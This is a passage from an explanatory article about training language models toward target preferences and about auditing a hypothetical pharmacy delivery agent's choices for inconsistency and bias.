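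The share of the six who chose an outcome became the target for training. If four of them preferred A, the small model should answer "A" with a probability of two thirds. For a target share *p*, training minimises

−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's own probabilities for the two answers. This sum is lowest when P(A) equals *p*. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary text, so that it would not lose its other abilities.

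After training on about 10,000 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of test questions, up from 73.2. Its answers on American policy also showed less political bias. On the open questions, the share of answers with the highest utility fell a little, from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, so the new values had about as little effect on those answers as the old ones had.

Mazeika and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it does show that training can move fitted utilities. It has an obvious weakness as a way of giving a model the public's values, because the target came from another language model and no citizen took part. The utilities of capable models resemble one another, so the simulated citizens may share some of the biases that the training was meant to remove. The procedure also counts votes without any deliberation, even though deliberation is the main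 reason for holding an assembly.

The target can also be a formula. Researchers have fine-tuned language models on economic models of moral preference and tested them on Moral Machine dilemmas. In one such economic model, an agent gives part of its weight, *k*, to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, and the rest to its own gain. Take the two pharmacies that can lend each other a van. For each pair of emergencies, lending costs a pharmacy 1.0 whatever the other does, but each gains 2.0 if both lend. Compared with refusing, lending is then worth

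−1.0 × (1 − k) + 2.0 × k = 3k − 1

so the agent lends if *k* is above one third. A formula has the advantage that anyone can work out the right answer to a new case and check whether the retrained model gives it. But the Moral Machine is a limited test of this, because its dilemmas contain no probabilities.

### What an audit should vary and record

The pharmacy's own audit should use the kind of decision the agent will make, and change one thing at a time:

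| What to vary | In the van's case |
|---|---|
| Order | List the routine round first, then second |
| Answers allowed | The two trips only; then also "no preference", "ask the pharmacist" and other ways to deliver the medicine |
| Reasoning | An immediate answer, then an answer after reasoning |
| Task | The dispatch log, a reply to a customer, a report to the manager |
| Amounts | An added risk from 1 to 60 percentage points, and from one parcel to fifty |
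| Facts that should not matter | The patient's name, nationality and religion |

Combining two orders, three sets of answers, two kinds of reasoning and three tasks gives 36 versions of every case. A pharmacist would not answer all of them, but a language model can. Each version needs repeating, especially near the point where the agent switches its answer. With 20 answers, a true 50 to 50 split will quite often look like 60 to 40.

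For each version with two trips, the auditor looks for the added risk at which the agent switches from the routine round to the first patient. Dividing the round's value of 1.0 by that risk gives the implied weight of an admission. If the agent never switches, or switches back and forth, no single weight fits its choices, and the auditor should report that instead of an average.

The auditor should record the exact prompts, the version of the model and its settings, because a later update may change the results. The auditor should also keep every answer with the order of the options, and count refusals and "no preference" as results. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their tests in advance, so that nobody can pick the most striking format afterwards, and that others then try to overturn the findings. Once the van is running, the auditor can compare the switching points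 with the agent's real decisions.

If the agent switches at 15 points in the dispatch log and at 35 when replying to a customer, the implied weights are 6.7 and 2.9. Patients whose risk lies between those points will get different answers in the two settings, so the pharmacy could have the agent refer them to the pharmacist. If the switch in the dispatch log moves from 15 points to 20 when only the patient's name changes, the agent is weighting one person's admission a third more heavily than another's. The pharmacy should not let it dispatch the van until someone has fixed that.
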